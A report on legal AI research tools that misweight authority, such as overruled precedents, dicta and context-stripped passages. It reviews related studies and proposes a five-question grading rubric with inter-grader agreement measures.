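One repair is to rank cases from higher courts higher in search results. *Legal-R1* (2026) describes a system that searches Chinese law in several rounds and gives each case an authority score based on the level of the court that decided it. The score is 1.1 for 195 cases, 1.05 for 3,731 and 1.0 for the other 49,351. If the system multiplies similarity by this score, a top-tier case with a similarity of 0.80 rises to 0.88, still below a bottom-tier case at 0.90. The adjustment would then matter mainly between cases of nearly equal similarity, and it can't rank by authority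 the 93 percent of cases that share the lowest score. A much larger bonus for high courts could push their barely relevant decisions above useful decisions of lower courts.

A fixed score would also suit American law poorly, because an American product could not rank anything by authority without the name of the court that will hear the case.

### Passages cut from their context

Dividing opinions into passages can remove the information a reader needs to judge them. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) describes a language model that received a passage without the data identifying its source, so it could not identify which judgment the passage came from. A model without that data can't identify the court or the date either.

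The paper's repair was to condense each judgment into a structured summary of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Summaries of about ten judgments then fit into the model's input, and the model could name the parties or the case number in its answer. A summary could easily also include the court and date. Recording the holding is riskier, because a mistake there would carry over into every answer that used the summary.

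Tools can also take a passage out of its context within an opinion. A Lexis+ AI answer cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new Missouri law made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor. In that opinion, the Missouri Supreme Court described the law and then struck it down. The answer described the law correctly but treated it as still in force, which is a weighting error. The model may have received an excerpt that omitted the outcome, or it may have received the outcome and failed to use it.

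*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written research reports on Chinese law, gives an example of a report attributing a party's argument to the court. The report said that an appeals court had treated a family's transfer of land-use rights as a gift contract. One of the parties had argued this, and the court had rejected the argument. The phrase "gift contract dispute" appeared in the judgment only as a label for the type of case.

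Statutes have the same weakness. Hudson de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, points to an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that lists only "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charities. The item has no legal effect without the article's opening clauses, which bar governments from taxing these bodies. De Martim proposes storing each provision with its place in the larger text, so that a search that finds the item also returns the clauses that govern it. The argument is convincing for statutes, which have a formal outline, but judicial opinions rarely mark where a party's argument ends and the court's reasoning begins.

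### Old rules in the training text

A language model also draws on what it learned in training. Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model's training data may contain far more text supporting the general rule, and the model may follow that text instead of the retrieved documents. The same could happen when a court overrules a long-standing precedent. For example, *Dobbs* ended *Casey*'s "undue burden" standard for abortion laws in 2022, but three decades of opinions, briefs and articles repeat it.

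The best example is Ask Practical Law AI's answer that the undue burden standard still applied. It cited three practice guides that all discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. When Lexis+ AI made the same mistake, its source contained a passage describing the old standard as law. Ask Practical Law AI's sources had the current law, so the old rule may well have come from the model's training, though possibly the model received only a background passage from each guide.

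Demir found that models retain much case law. When shown only a case's citation, without the passage that discussed it, the strongest models picked the right holding from five options about three times in four. This makes it plausible that a model would state an overruled rule from memory, but it doesn't show that older rules outweigh newer ones. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that models do worse on the decisions of lower courts, and attributes this to less exposure in training. That finding doesn't address the age of the rule, so the claim that outdated doctrine dominates the training text remains a reasonable guess.

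### Recognizing that one case overrules another

Retrieving the newer decision could correct an outdated rule if the model understands what that decision did. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* They used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each matching an overruling decision with the precedent or precedents it rejected. The cases came from a government reference work that lists a precedent as overruled only if a majority of the Court explicitly overruled it.

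Five models received the full text of overruling decisions with a median length of about 17,600 words. In the first task, a model had to name every case that the decision overruled. In the second, it had to say whether the decision overruled a named precedent, answering "true," "false" or "unknown." The right answer was always "true." In the third, it had to say whether the older case had overruled the newer one, which is impossible.

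| Model | Names every overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Some of the wrong answers in the first task were incomplete. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two precedents, and one answer named only the more recent one. Other answers named a case that the opinion only mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered a question about a 1914 decision with a case from 1925.

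The two best models failed differently in the second task. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly denied the overruling five times, so it was right in 95 percent of the cases where it committed to an answer. GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. GPT-5 had the higher score, but its errors would do more harm in legal research because its wrong denials present overruled cases as good law.

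The high scores on the third task are weak evidence of legal understanding, because the models had the year of each case and a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored 100 percent.

Accuracy was also lower for older overruling decisions. GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 82 percent of decisions from 1954 to 2025, 54 percent of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35 percent of those from 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined less, from 75 to 72 to 65 percent. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so GPT-5's 35 percent is six correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to training on mostly modern legal text, which leaves models less familiar with older terms and citation styles. This differs from the idea that old doctrine crowds out new law in training, since much of the text that repeats *Casey*'s standard, which is no longer law, is modern.

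These scores are for models from mid-2025, so they don't show the limits of current ones. By October 2026, Demir was testing newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models in the study had to read whole opinions, which made the task harder than it would be with a research product that supplied only the key passage. But the study tested only explicit overrulings and left out the harder cases in which a court narrows or undermines a precedent without overruling it.

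### Following whatever the search supplies

A model that reads its documents well can still make mistakes if the documents are misleading. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly models follow the text they receive. It used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union legal act affects another. The questions cover seven relationships in roughly equal numbers, including express repeal, implied repeal, and extensions of an act's validity or scope. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them from pairs of official documents dating from 1953 to 2025.

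Seven models answered the questions first without documents, then with the two real acts, and then with altered versions of the acts. The altered versions changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between provisions, or added distracting material, but never stated the wrong answer outright. The instructions allowed the models to discount material that seemed misleading. The researchers ran a similar test on medical exam questions for comparison.

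| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, real documents | EU law, altered documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44% | 80% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 20% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% | 12% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53% | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54% | 88% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 19% |

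Every model did much better when given the real documents. With them, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 99 percent of the questions on implied repeal, even though in an implied repeal the newer act never states that it repeals the older one. A capable model can therefore often work out that the law has changed when it has both texts. This is good evidence for the simple repair of making sure the search returns the newer authority along with the older one.

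With altered documents, six of the seven models did worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing. This shows that they follow supplied text even when it contradicts what they would otherwise have answered. It is weaker evidence that they misjudge authority, because a regulation with a forged date might mislead a lawyer too. Legal databases don't normally contain forgeries, and an altered document only approximates the genuine text in them that has lost its legal force.

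Molfetta and colleagues conclude that deference to misleading sources is worse in law than in medicine, and worse in larger models. Their figures do not consistently support either conclusion. Four of the seven models scored lower on altered medical documents than on altered legal ones, and the contrast with medicine comes mainly from the two GPT-OSS models. Size made little difference within a model family. The larger Qwen3 model resisted the altered documents slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models were almost level. Llama 3.1 resisted them best, but it also used the real documents least.

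### How an overruled rule loses its citation

Since models follow what they are given, a product could check a citator and exclude cases with warnings. But a warning such as KeyCite's red flag applies to a whole case, even if only one point in it is bad law. If an opinion settles five questions and a later court overrules it on one, a product that excludes the opinion loses four sound rulings, while one that ignores the flag may present the overruled ruling as current.

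The timing of the check matters as well. Magesh and colleagues suspected that AI-Assisted Research applied it too late. In the answer about the equity clean-up doctrine, the process may have worked like this:

1. The search retrieved a Missouri appeals court decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on the issue.
2. The language model wrote a sentence based on the decision.
3. A separate step added citations to the finished text, but skipped any case with a red flag.
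4. The sentence reached the reader with no citation.

The retrieval and the missing citation are facts, but the separate citation step is an inference. It is supported by the researchers' finding that none of the answers they graded cited a red-flagged case, although some discussed such cases. The step that added citations could also have failed for an unrelated reason.

If the inference is right, a safeguard against citing bad law made bad law harder to notice. One repair would be to keep the citation and display the warning next to it. Another would be to run the check before the model writes and give it both the flagged case and the decision that overruled it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* reports results with real documents that suggest models could use both well, though that test covered EU legislation, not American case law. Just removing the flagged case beforehand would be less safe,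 because the model might still know the old rule from training.

### Storing rank and time as data

A more ambitious repair is to record each authority's status explicitly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from text. De Martim, who works for Brazil's Federal Senate, argues that a legal database should store the events that change the law, such as enactments, amendments, repeals and court rulings. Amendments often state only the new wording, so finding out what a statute said on a given day means applying every earlier change in order. A fixed procedure can do this reliably, and the language model would only have to interpret the question and write the answer.

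The database would keep two dates for each change: the date it takes legal effect and the date it first appeared in the official record. Suppose a legislature passes an amendment in March that applies retroactively from January. The amended rule governs a dispute over events in February, but a lawyer who wrote a brief in February could not have known about it. A system with only one date would be wrong about either which rule governs the dispute or what the lawyer could have known.

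Some changes in the law have no clear event to record. A new statute may conflict with an old one without repealing it, and lawyers may disagree about whether the old one is still in force. De Martim would have the system flag such conflicts for a person to resolve. The paper focuses on legislation and explains what a reliable database would need. It does not compare its design with existing systems, so it does not show how many errors the design would prevent.

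The logic that Di Florio and colleagues developed for the English civil courts does something similar for precedents. It derives a case's status from the rank of the courts, the order of the decisions and which side won. A contrary later decision overrules a precedent only if the later court had the power to do so. If the later court ignored a precedent that bound it, English lawyers call its decision *per incuriam*, meaning made through lack of care. The logic then disregards that decision and restores the force of the precedent it seemed to overrule. It identifies such decisions by tracing the chain of earlier precedents behind each decision.

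The work is theoretical, and it gives each case a single outcome, for the plaintiff or the defendant, so it can't represent an opinion that a later court overruled on only one issue. A warning flag that applies to a whole case is misleading for the same reason. A database that recorded the status of each issue separately would solve this, but someone would first have to divide each opinion into issues, and lawyers would not always divide it the same way.

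### More sources, more ways to misuse them

One possible repair is to give a system better search tools, and *LegalCiteTrust* is the most detailed test of this idea. Li and colleagues started with 13,622 Chinese legal research documents and kept the 72 that cited at least one case and at least five statutes or other written rules. They turned each into a task with a main question and several subtopics, and asked AI systems to write a full research report.

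They scored each report for coverage of the required topics, for support (how much legal authority it supplied) and for trust (how reliable its citations were). Trust combines three scores for each citation. Existence asks whether the source is real, fidelity whether the report describes it accurately, and applicability whether it supports the claim. Each is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the three are multiplied:

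trust for one citation = existence × fidelity × applicability

If a report cites a real statute but omits a key condition when describing it and uses it to support too broad a claim, the citation scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A citation to an invented source always scores zero. A report's trust score is the average of its citation scores, and its overall score is (coverage + support) × trust, with a maximum of 2.

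The scheme catches some weighting errors but spreads them across the three scores. An expired statute loses half of its existence score, and a rule applied too broadly scores lower on applicability, so the trust scores combine weighting errors with fabrication and misrepresentation. The scheme doesn't penalize a report for relying on a low-ranking court, and it gives full marks for existence to a case that a higher court has rejected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a version for common law countries would need criteria for precedential force and later treatment.

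To see what search contributes, the researchers gave one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, progressively more tools. They then took the reports it wrote with statute and case search and had a language model revise them in two ways.

| Setup | Support | Trust | Overall | Case citations in 72 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Statute search | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Statute and case search | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.03 | 146 |
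| Statute, case and web search | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 73 |
| Statute and case search, revised for existence | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 104 |
| Statute and case search, revised for all three | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 74 |

Adding case search raised support from 0.34 to 0.49 but lowered trust from 0.80 to 0.74. The model's handling of statutes hardly changed, but it now cited 146 cases instead of two, and it used cases less reliably than statutes, with an average fidelity of 0.81 compared with 0.94. Case search gave the model more material of a kind that is harder to use correctly, rather than making the model less careful.

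A similar pattern appeared across the seven systems compared. Qwen's deep research system made nearly 1,400 citations and had the lowest trust score, 0.72. Farui, a Chinese legal product, had the highest, 0.91, but it cited no cases and covered only about 40 percent of the required content. A system can earn a high trust score by avoiding difficult authorities, so the trust score is of little use without the other scores.

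In the revision experiment, feedback only on whether each source existed raised the reports' trust score from 0.74 to 0.81. Feedback on existence, fidelity and applicability raised it to 0.89. Checking fidelity and applicability therefore added about as much as checking existence, which matters for any vendor that checks only whether a case is real.

The average applicability score fell from 0.83 to 0.76 after the existence check. Li and colleagues take this to mean that removing invented cases does not fix the misuse of real ones. Most of the fall may come from the scoring method, which gives a source full marks for fidelity and applicability when those checks can't be run. If every invented case received these marks, the real ones averaged only about 0.79 before the revision. Even so, removing the invented cases left the misuse of real ones largely unchanged.

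Some of the gain from the full revision came from deleting authorities rather than using them better, since the number of case citations fell by half. The three-part check that produced the final scores also supplied the feedback for the revision, so the revised text should score well on that check. A fresh panel of lawyers might have seen less improvement.

### Declining to cite

When the right authority is missing from the search results, the best response is to say so. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir tested whether models do this. The test used 5,314 passages from CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from American opinions in which a court cites a case and states its holding. The model gets each passage with the holding removed and has to choose the missing holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these," and in 1,670 items replaced the correct holding with a similarly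 worded one from another case.

Six generative models chose a wrong holding in those 1,670 items, at rates ranging from 38 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86 percent for GPT-4o mini. Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding 30 percent of the time, but it also answered "none" for 26 percent of the items that included the right holding. Each generative model made that mistake less than 8 percent of the time.

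Combining the two kinds of model worked better than using either alone. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model called pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Unnecessary reviews, where the right holding was available but the item was still sent to a person, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. A firm would therefore do roughly one more unnecessary review for each wrong citation it avoided, which seems worthwhile when a wrong citation can end up in a court filing.

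The generative models ran with little or no reasoning, and might do better with extended reasoning about each passage. The errors in this test are also closer to misrepresentation than to wrong weight, because the model attributes one case's holding to another. Demir did not test overruled cases or cases from the wrong jurisdiction, but notes that these can also leave a proposition without authority. Such errors would probably be harder to catch, because an overruled holding can fit the passage perfectly, while a replaced holding fits imperfectly, which can lead a careful model to abstain.

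## Grading answers with legal experts

Every error rate for legal AI depends on someone, usually a lawyer, deciding that an answer is wrong. This decision is hard when the error is one of weight, and how a study organizes its grading can change the result considerably. Anyone planning a test has six choices to make before grading starts.

### Step 1: Choose the unit

Graders can mark a whole answer, each claim in it, or each citation. Whole-answer grading comes closest to what a user experiences, but it hides detail. Under the rules Magesh and colleagues used, an answer with a wrong date and an overruled case would count as one error, and the grades would not show that the answer included an overruled case.

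The three legal analysts who worked with Verma graded individual citations. This method counts faulty citations but can miss an error like the one about *Lapham*, which was in how the answer compared that case with two others.

Experts can probably grade errors of weight best by assessing each claim together with the source cited for it, then judging whether the whole answer gives controlling authority its proper place. Splitting an answer can also help graders agree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal writing, reports that experts' agreement on correctness in the LeMAJ project rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they graded each legal point separately.

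The instructions should also cover indirect support, where the cited source in turn cites an applicable one. Magesh and colleagues sensibly accepted it, but the grader then needs to check the second source as well. For example, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* was still good law but described a case that no longer was.

### Step 2: Choose the graders

Graders need to know the relevant court system, and one grader is rarely enough. In 1968, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. According to Nagl, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. The usual formula for averaging implies that three professors would reach about 0.81, so the second and third graders provide more than half of the improvement from one grader to 17. Recent studies also commonly use three graders, including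 *PLawBench* (2026), a test of Chinese legal tasks.

Published costs vary widely. *LexRubric* (2026), another Chinese test, reports paying each expert about $1.50 per task, or $221 for three experts to score 50 tasks. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 side-by-side comparisons from practicing attorneys and valued the time at about $48,500, or $16 per judgment. They counted law firm time at $1,000 an hour and other attorneys' time at $125, though much of the work was unpaid.

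Preparing a question can take far longer than grading an answer to it. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on American law, reports about four attorney-hours for each of 413 questions, or roughly 1,650 hours in all. That time covers writing the question, the model answer, the list of sources and the grading criteria. Without such materials, a lawyer grading an answer about unfamiliar law has to do much of the same research first.

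### Step 3: Decide what graders may consult

Verma's analysts saw the passage containing the citation and the full text of the cited case. This was enough to judge whether the case supported the passage, but not whether a later court had overruled the case. Magesh and colleagues used different references for different questions, including Shepard's data on how one Supreme Court case treated another and Bloomberg Law articles on splits between circuits. For questions about well-known doctrines, they relied on their own knowledge.

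Lawyers grading the weight an answer gives to an authority need the full opinion, a citator, the name of the court that will hear the case, and the date as of which to judge the answer. Drozdov and colleagues wrote an "as of" date into questions whose answers might change. Without one, a grader working in July 2026 could mark down an answer from May that correctly called *Humphrey's Executor* good law.

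A model answer reduces disagreement between graders but does not remove it. Nagl describes 15 German mock exam scripts, each marked by 15 or 16 graders who had a model answer but no point scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. In another German comparison, the spread was 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one.

### Step 4: Hide the source and the other grades

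Graders may favor a product they like, and Nagl notes that they tend to move their own grade toward one they have already seen. The second grader should therefore work without seeing the first grader's marks, as the regrader for Magesh and colleagues did. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) mixed essays by eight language models with essays by 42 Thai law students, and did not even tell the examiners that any came from a model.

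Graders may recognize a research product by its layout, so someone else should convert the answers to plain text. The plain-text version should describe any warning symbols in words. If a product shows a red flag next to an overruled case, removing the flag introduces an error that was not in the answer the user saw.

### Step 5: Settle disagreements

All graders should finish independently before they compare grades. The organizers can then take a majority vote, average the scores, or ask the graders to discuss the answer until they agree. Drozdov and colleagues took a majority vote of three attorneys. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI for Korean court work, used discussion and dropped the items on which its three attorneys and the original annotator could not agree.

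Dropping the questions on which experts disagree gives a cleaner answer key, but it may remove many of the hardest questions about weight. The resulting error rate applies only to settled law, so the study should report how many questions it dropped and why.

### Step 6: Score severity separately

Identifying what is wrong with a citation is a separate judgment from deciding how much the error matters. A simple severity scale has three levels: 0 if the error makes no practical difference, 1 if it needs correcting but the advice stands, and 2 if correcting it would change the advice.

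A study's headline result can depend mostly on how it combines small and large errors. Drozdov and colleagues gave each criterion one to three points, with three for the central legal conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model they tested, earned 85 percent of the available points, but it met every criterion, with sources that checked out, on only 43 percent of the questions.

### A rubric with five questions

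The rubric below separates weighting errors from fabrication and misrepresentation. The grader applies it to each claim-source pair, for a specific court and date.

| Question | Pass | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source exists and is the one named | An invented case |
| Content | The source contains the claim, and the answer attributes it to the right speaker | A losing party's argument given as the court's view |
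| Status | The rule was in force on this point on the chosen date | An overruled case or repealed statute given as current |
| Rank | The answer gives the passage the force it has in the chosen court | A dictum given as a holding, or a binding case as one view among several |
| Scope | The rule covers the situation to which the answer applies it | A missing exception or condition |

Each entry is "pass," "fail," "disputed" or "not checked." Nagl reports that graders agree more on yes-or-no verdicts than on finer scales, though partly because coarse labels leave out detail. The severity score records some of that detail.

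Grading of a pair ends if it fails on existence or content, because there is little point in weighing a ruling that doesn't exist or that the answer has misdescribed. Only failures on the last three questions count as weighting errors. Graders record each mistake once, under the first question that describes it. German examination law has a related rule that forbids examiners from penalizing a mistake again in the later steps that follow from it.

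### An invented answer, graded

Dana Reyes's dispute over her repossessed car can serve as a test. The lender emailed her on the day it took the car, and she had never agreed to receive notices by email. Suppose the lender's lawyer asks a research tool whether the notice was valid. The case is before the federal trial court in Columbus, Ohio, in 2026, and the tool answers:

> Yes. The Sixth Circuit held in *Adler* that an email is written notice, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Bream*. Under *Crane*, a Sixth Circuit decision, a lender may send notice on the day of the repossession. A borrower who sues and loses must pay the lender's legal fees, as the Sixth Circuit held in *Dunmore*.

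All four cases exist in this invented example. In *Adler*, the lender had sent a paper letter, and the court added in passing that an email would also do. In *Bream*, the Ninth Circuit accepted an email because the borrower had agreed to electronic notices. The court in *Crane* did allow same-day notice, but Congress has since required ten days. In *Dunmore*, the court refused to award the lender its fees.

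| Source | Existence | Content | Status | Rank | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adler* | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (dictum given as a holding) | Pass | 2 |
| *Bream* | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail (borrower's consent omitted) | 1 |
| *Crane* | Pass | Pass | Fail (Congress changed the rule) | Pass | Pass | 2 |
| *Dunmore* | Pass | Fail (decided the opposite) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | 1 |

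The error about *Crane* is the most damaging, because the lender gave too little notice whatever form the notice took. Correcting the error about *Adler* would change the answer in Columbus from a firm "yes" to an open question. Correcting only the error about *Bream* would not change the advice as long as *Adler* seemed binding.

A checker that only detects invented cases would find no errors in this answer, and a whole-answer grader would report one hallucination. Under the rubric, the answer has three weighting errors and one misrepresentation, though real answers would rarely have this many errors.

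### Correcting agreement for chance

A rubric is only useful if different graders apply it in the same way. The simplest measure is how often they choose the same label, but some matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two graders, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label.

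The regrader for Magesh and colleagues matched the original label on 41 of 48 answers, or 85.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply chance agreement of about 37 percent ((0.854 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77)). Two graders who assigned "accurate," "incomplete" and "hallucinated" at random in the same proportions would therefore have matched on about 18 of the 48 answers. Beyond those 18, the actual graders matched on about 23 of the remaining 30, or 77 percent, which is the agreement that kappa measures.

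This is good agreement for difficult legal grading, but it covers only the final label. Two lawyers could agree that an answer was hallucinated while one blamed an overruled case and the other a misread holding. The sample also included a slightly larger share of questions about citation format, which have nothing to do with weight. With 48 answers, the true agreement rate could be between about 72 and 94 percent.

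### Why two measures can disagree

Verma had three analysts label the same twenty citations, ten from court opinions and ten from legal briefs, as on point or not. Verma reported their agreement using Fleiss' kappa, the equivalent of Cohen's measure for three graders, and an alternative called Gwet's AC1. The two measures nearly matched for the court opinions but were far apart for the briefs.

Verma did not report how often each label appeared, but only one split reproduces the published figures for each set.

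| | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Citations on which all three analysts agreed | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Common label and rare label, out of 30 | 19 and 11 | 28 and 2 |
| Average agreement between two analysts | 93% | 87% |
| Chance agreement according to Fleiss | 54% | 88% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.86 | −0.07 |
| Chance agreement according to Gwet | 46% | 12% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

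Agreement between pairs is higher than three-way agreement because a citation with a two-to-one split still has one matching pair out of three. For the briefs, pairwise agreement is (8 + 2 × 1/3) / 10, or 87 percent.

Both measures then use the formula for kappa but estimate chance agreement differently. Fleiss' method uses the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 30 would match. For the briefs, that is (28/30)² + (2/30)², or 88 percent. The analysts agreed 87 percent of the time, slightly less than chance, so kappa is just below zero.

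Gwet's method assumes that graders agree by luck mainly when they are guessing, and that lopsided labels indicate little guessing. With two labels, it estimates chance agreement as 2 × (28/30) × (2/30), or 12 percent. The graders actually agreed on 87 percent of the answers, far more than that, so AC1 is high.

Verma is right that the low kappa results from the imbalance, not from frequent disagreement among the analysts. But the analysts used the rare label only twice, on different citations, so no two of them agreed that a brief citation deserved it. The sample therefore can't show whether they would recognize such a citation consistently, even with a high AC1.

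Ten citations are enough to expose instructions so unclear that graders diverge at once, but too few to establish that grading is reliable. The analysts were unanimous on eight of the ten, which is compatible with a true rate of unanimity anywhere between about 44 and 97 percent. Fleiss' kappa was −0.07, but it would have been 0.46 if both rare labels had fallen on the same citation. The analysts also labeled 13 citations from briefs that not all three shared. Across all 23, one analyst matched the labels Verma expected on 21 and another on only 16.

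Studies of weighting errors will often face this problem, because most citations should pass most of the rubric's questions. A study can reduce it by adding known errors to the sample used to measure agreement, so both labels are common. It should also publish the full counts so readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Disagreement that is not a mistake

Graders sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked something, or because the law or the grading standard allows two views.

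A question that names a court usually has a correct answer even when courts are split. Magesh and colleagues asked about the rule in a particular circuit, so a split among other circuits did not affect the correct answer. If the named circuit has not ruled, the correct answer is that the question is open there, and a tool that presents either side as settled has given nonbinding decisions too much weight.

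Disputed holdings are harder to grade because no database will settle them. Lawyers can disagree about whether *Lapham* covers cases with direct evidence of retaliation, or about how far the Supreme Court's unexplained interim orders reach.

Experts can also agree on what is wrong with an answer but disagree on how much it matters. In the Thai study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, for example, three examiners graded the same 15 essays under the official rules. On one question, some candidates reached the right result about a company director's authority but cited only the general rule, without the exception that decided the case. Two examiners gave these essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

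The official rules did not say how to treat this omission. Agreement on the ten essays about the other two questions was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. On the five essays about the director it was −0.34, which pulled the overall figure down to 0.36. The examiners disagreed mainly about this one gap in the rules, but the overall figure alone could suggest that they were unreliable in general.

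### One correct label or a record of views

There is a good case for insisting on one correct label, because without one nobody can calculate an error rate or compare two products. Many questions about weight also have an answer that a lawyer can look up. Treating every disagreement among graders as legitimate would excuse carelessness, including the graders' own. Drozdov and colleagues used only questions on which they expected attorneys to agree, which let them require a complete answer.

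The argument for recording the spread of experts' views is that forcing a single label can penalize a product for taking a defensible position or reward it for sharing the majority's taste. German examination law protects candidates from such a penalty by barring examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, though they may give it fewer points than a stronger one.

Neither approach suits all five questions in the rubric. The question of whether an authority exists, and most questions about its status and the court's rank, should have one label, and a grader who gets one wrong should correct it. Graders should be able to choose the label "disputed" for whether a passage is dictum and how far a holding extends.

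To keep graders from using that label to avoid a decision, the organizers can ask any dissenting grader to name the passage or authority behind their view. If the grader withdraws the dissent after seeing the source, the dissent was an error. If it still has a reasonable basis, the organizers record both views, and the error rate becomes a range. For example, if graders agree on 8 errors in 100 citations and dispute 5 more, the rate is between 8 and 13 percent.

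Even a careful rubric may be a poor way to judge overall quality. Yang and colleagues had a language model produce work at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Rankings from attorneys' side-by-side comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring. Attorneys preferred the better version in only 67 percent of single comparisons, and the high correlation came from combining many of them. Counting weighting errors still requires a rubric, because a preference doesn't show which authority an answer misjudged.

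### Language models as graders of whole answers

Because expert time is expensive, many recent tests have a language model grade the answers after comparing its marks with lawyers' on a sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can go badly wrong, using the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. Three language models drafted a judgment under exam conditions. The official committee marked the drafts out of 100, and GPT-4o then marked them using criteria taken from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

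| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three candidates that the committee failed. It also gave the worst draft nearly the same score as the best. The two graders differed most on legal provisions, the criterion covering whether the draft used existing, necessary and applicable law. The committee found both nonexistent articles and real ones applied to the wrong points, so its zeros reflect fabrication as well as errors of scope. The graders were much closer on language, which suggests that GPT-4o gave too much credit to text that merely sounded like a judgment. The study covers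 only three drafts and one older grading model, so it is a warning and not an estimate of how often such grading fails.

Drozdov and colleagues found much better agreement with newer models and narrower questions. Three attorneys and three models each decided whether answers met specific criteria, 341 decisions in all. Pairs of attorneys agreed on 83 percent of decisions, with a kappa of 0.64. The models agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86 to 87 percent, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.73.

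These figures don't show that the models graded better than attorneys, because the models were compared with a majority of three attorneys, which is a steadier standard than the one colleague each attorney was compared with. If each attorney made independent errors at the same rate, 83 percent agreement between pairs would mean each was wrong about 9 percent of the time. A fourth attorney of the same quality would then match the majority on about 89 percent of items, slightly more than the models did. GPT-5.4, which the researchers chose as their grader, also passed about 17 percent of the items the majority failed.

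Other recent results are mixed. In *LexRubric*, a model agreed with each of three experts on 79 percent of items on average, with a kappa of 0.59. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 grade four American law school exams with the professor's rubric, and Nagl reports that its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93. A high correlation means the model ranked the students much as the professors did, but its marks could still all be too generous.

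In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers agreed closely (alpha = 0.87), while the model grader sometimes accepted a similar but different legal concept as a match. Such a grader would probably miss errors of weight, where a small difference in wording can separate a holding from a dictum.

Models also tend to miss minority views. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 models grade the Thai essays, none reproduced the stricter examiner's marks on the disputed answers, and 22 scored in or near the majority's range. Choosing the model that best matches the majority would therefore hide a legitimate dispute.

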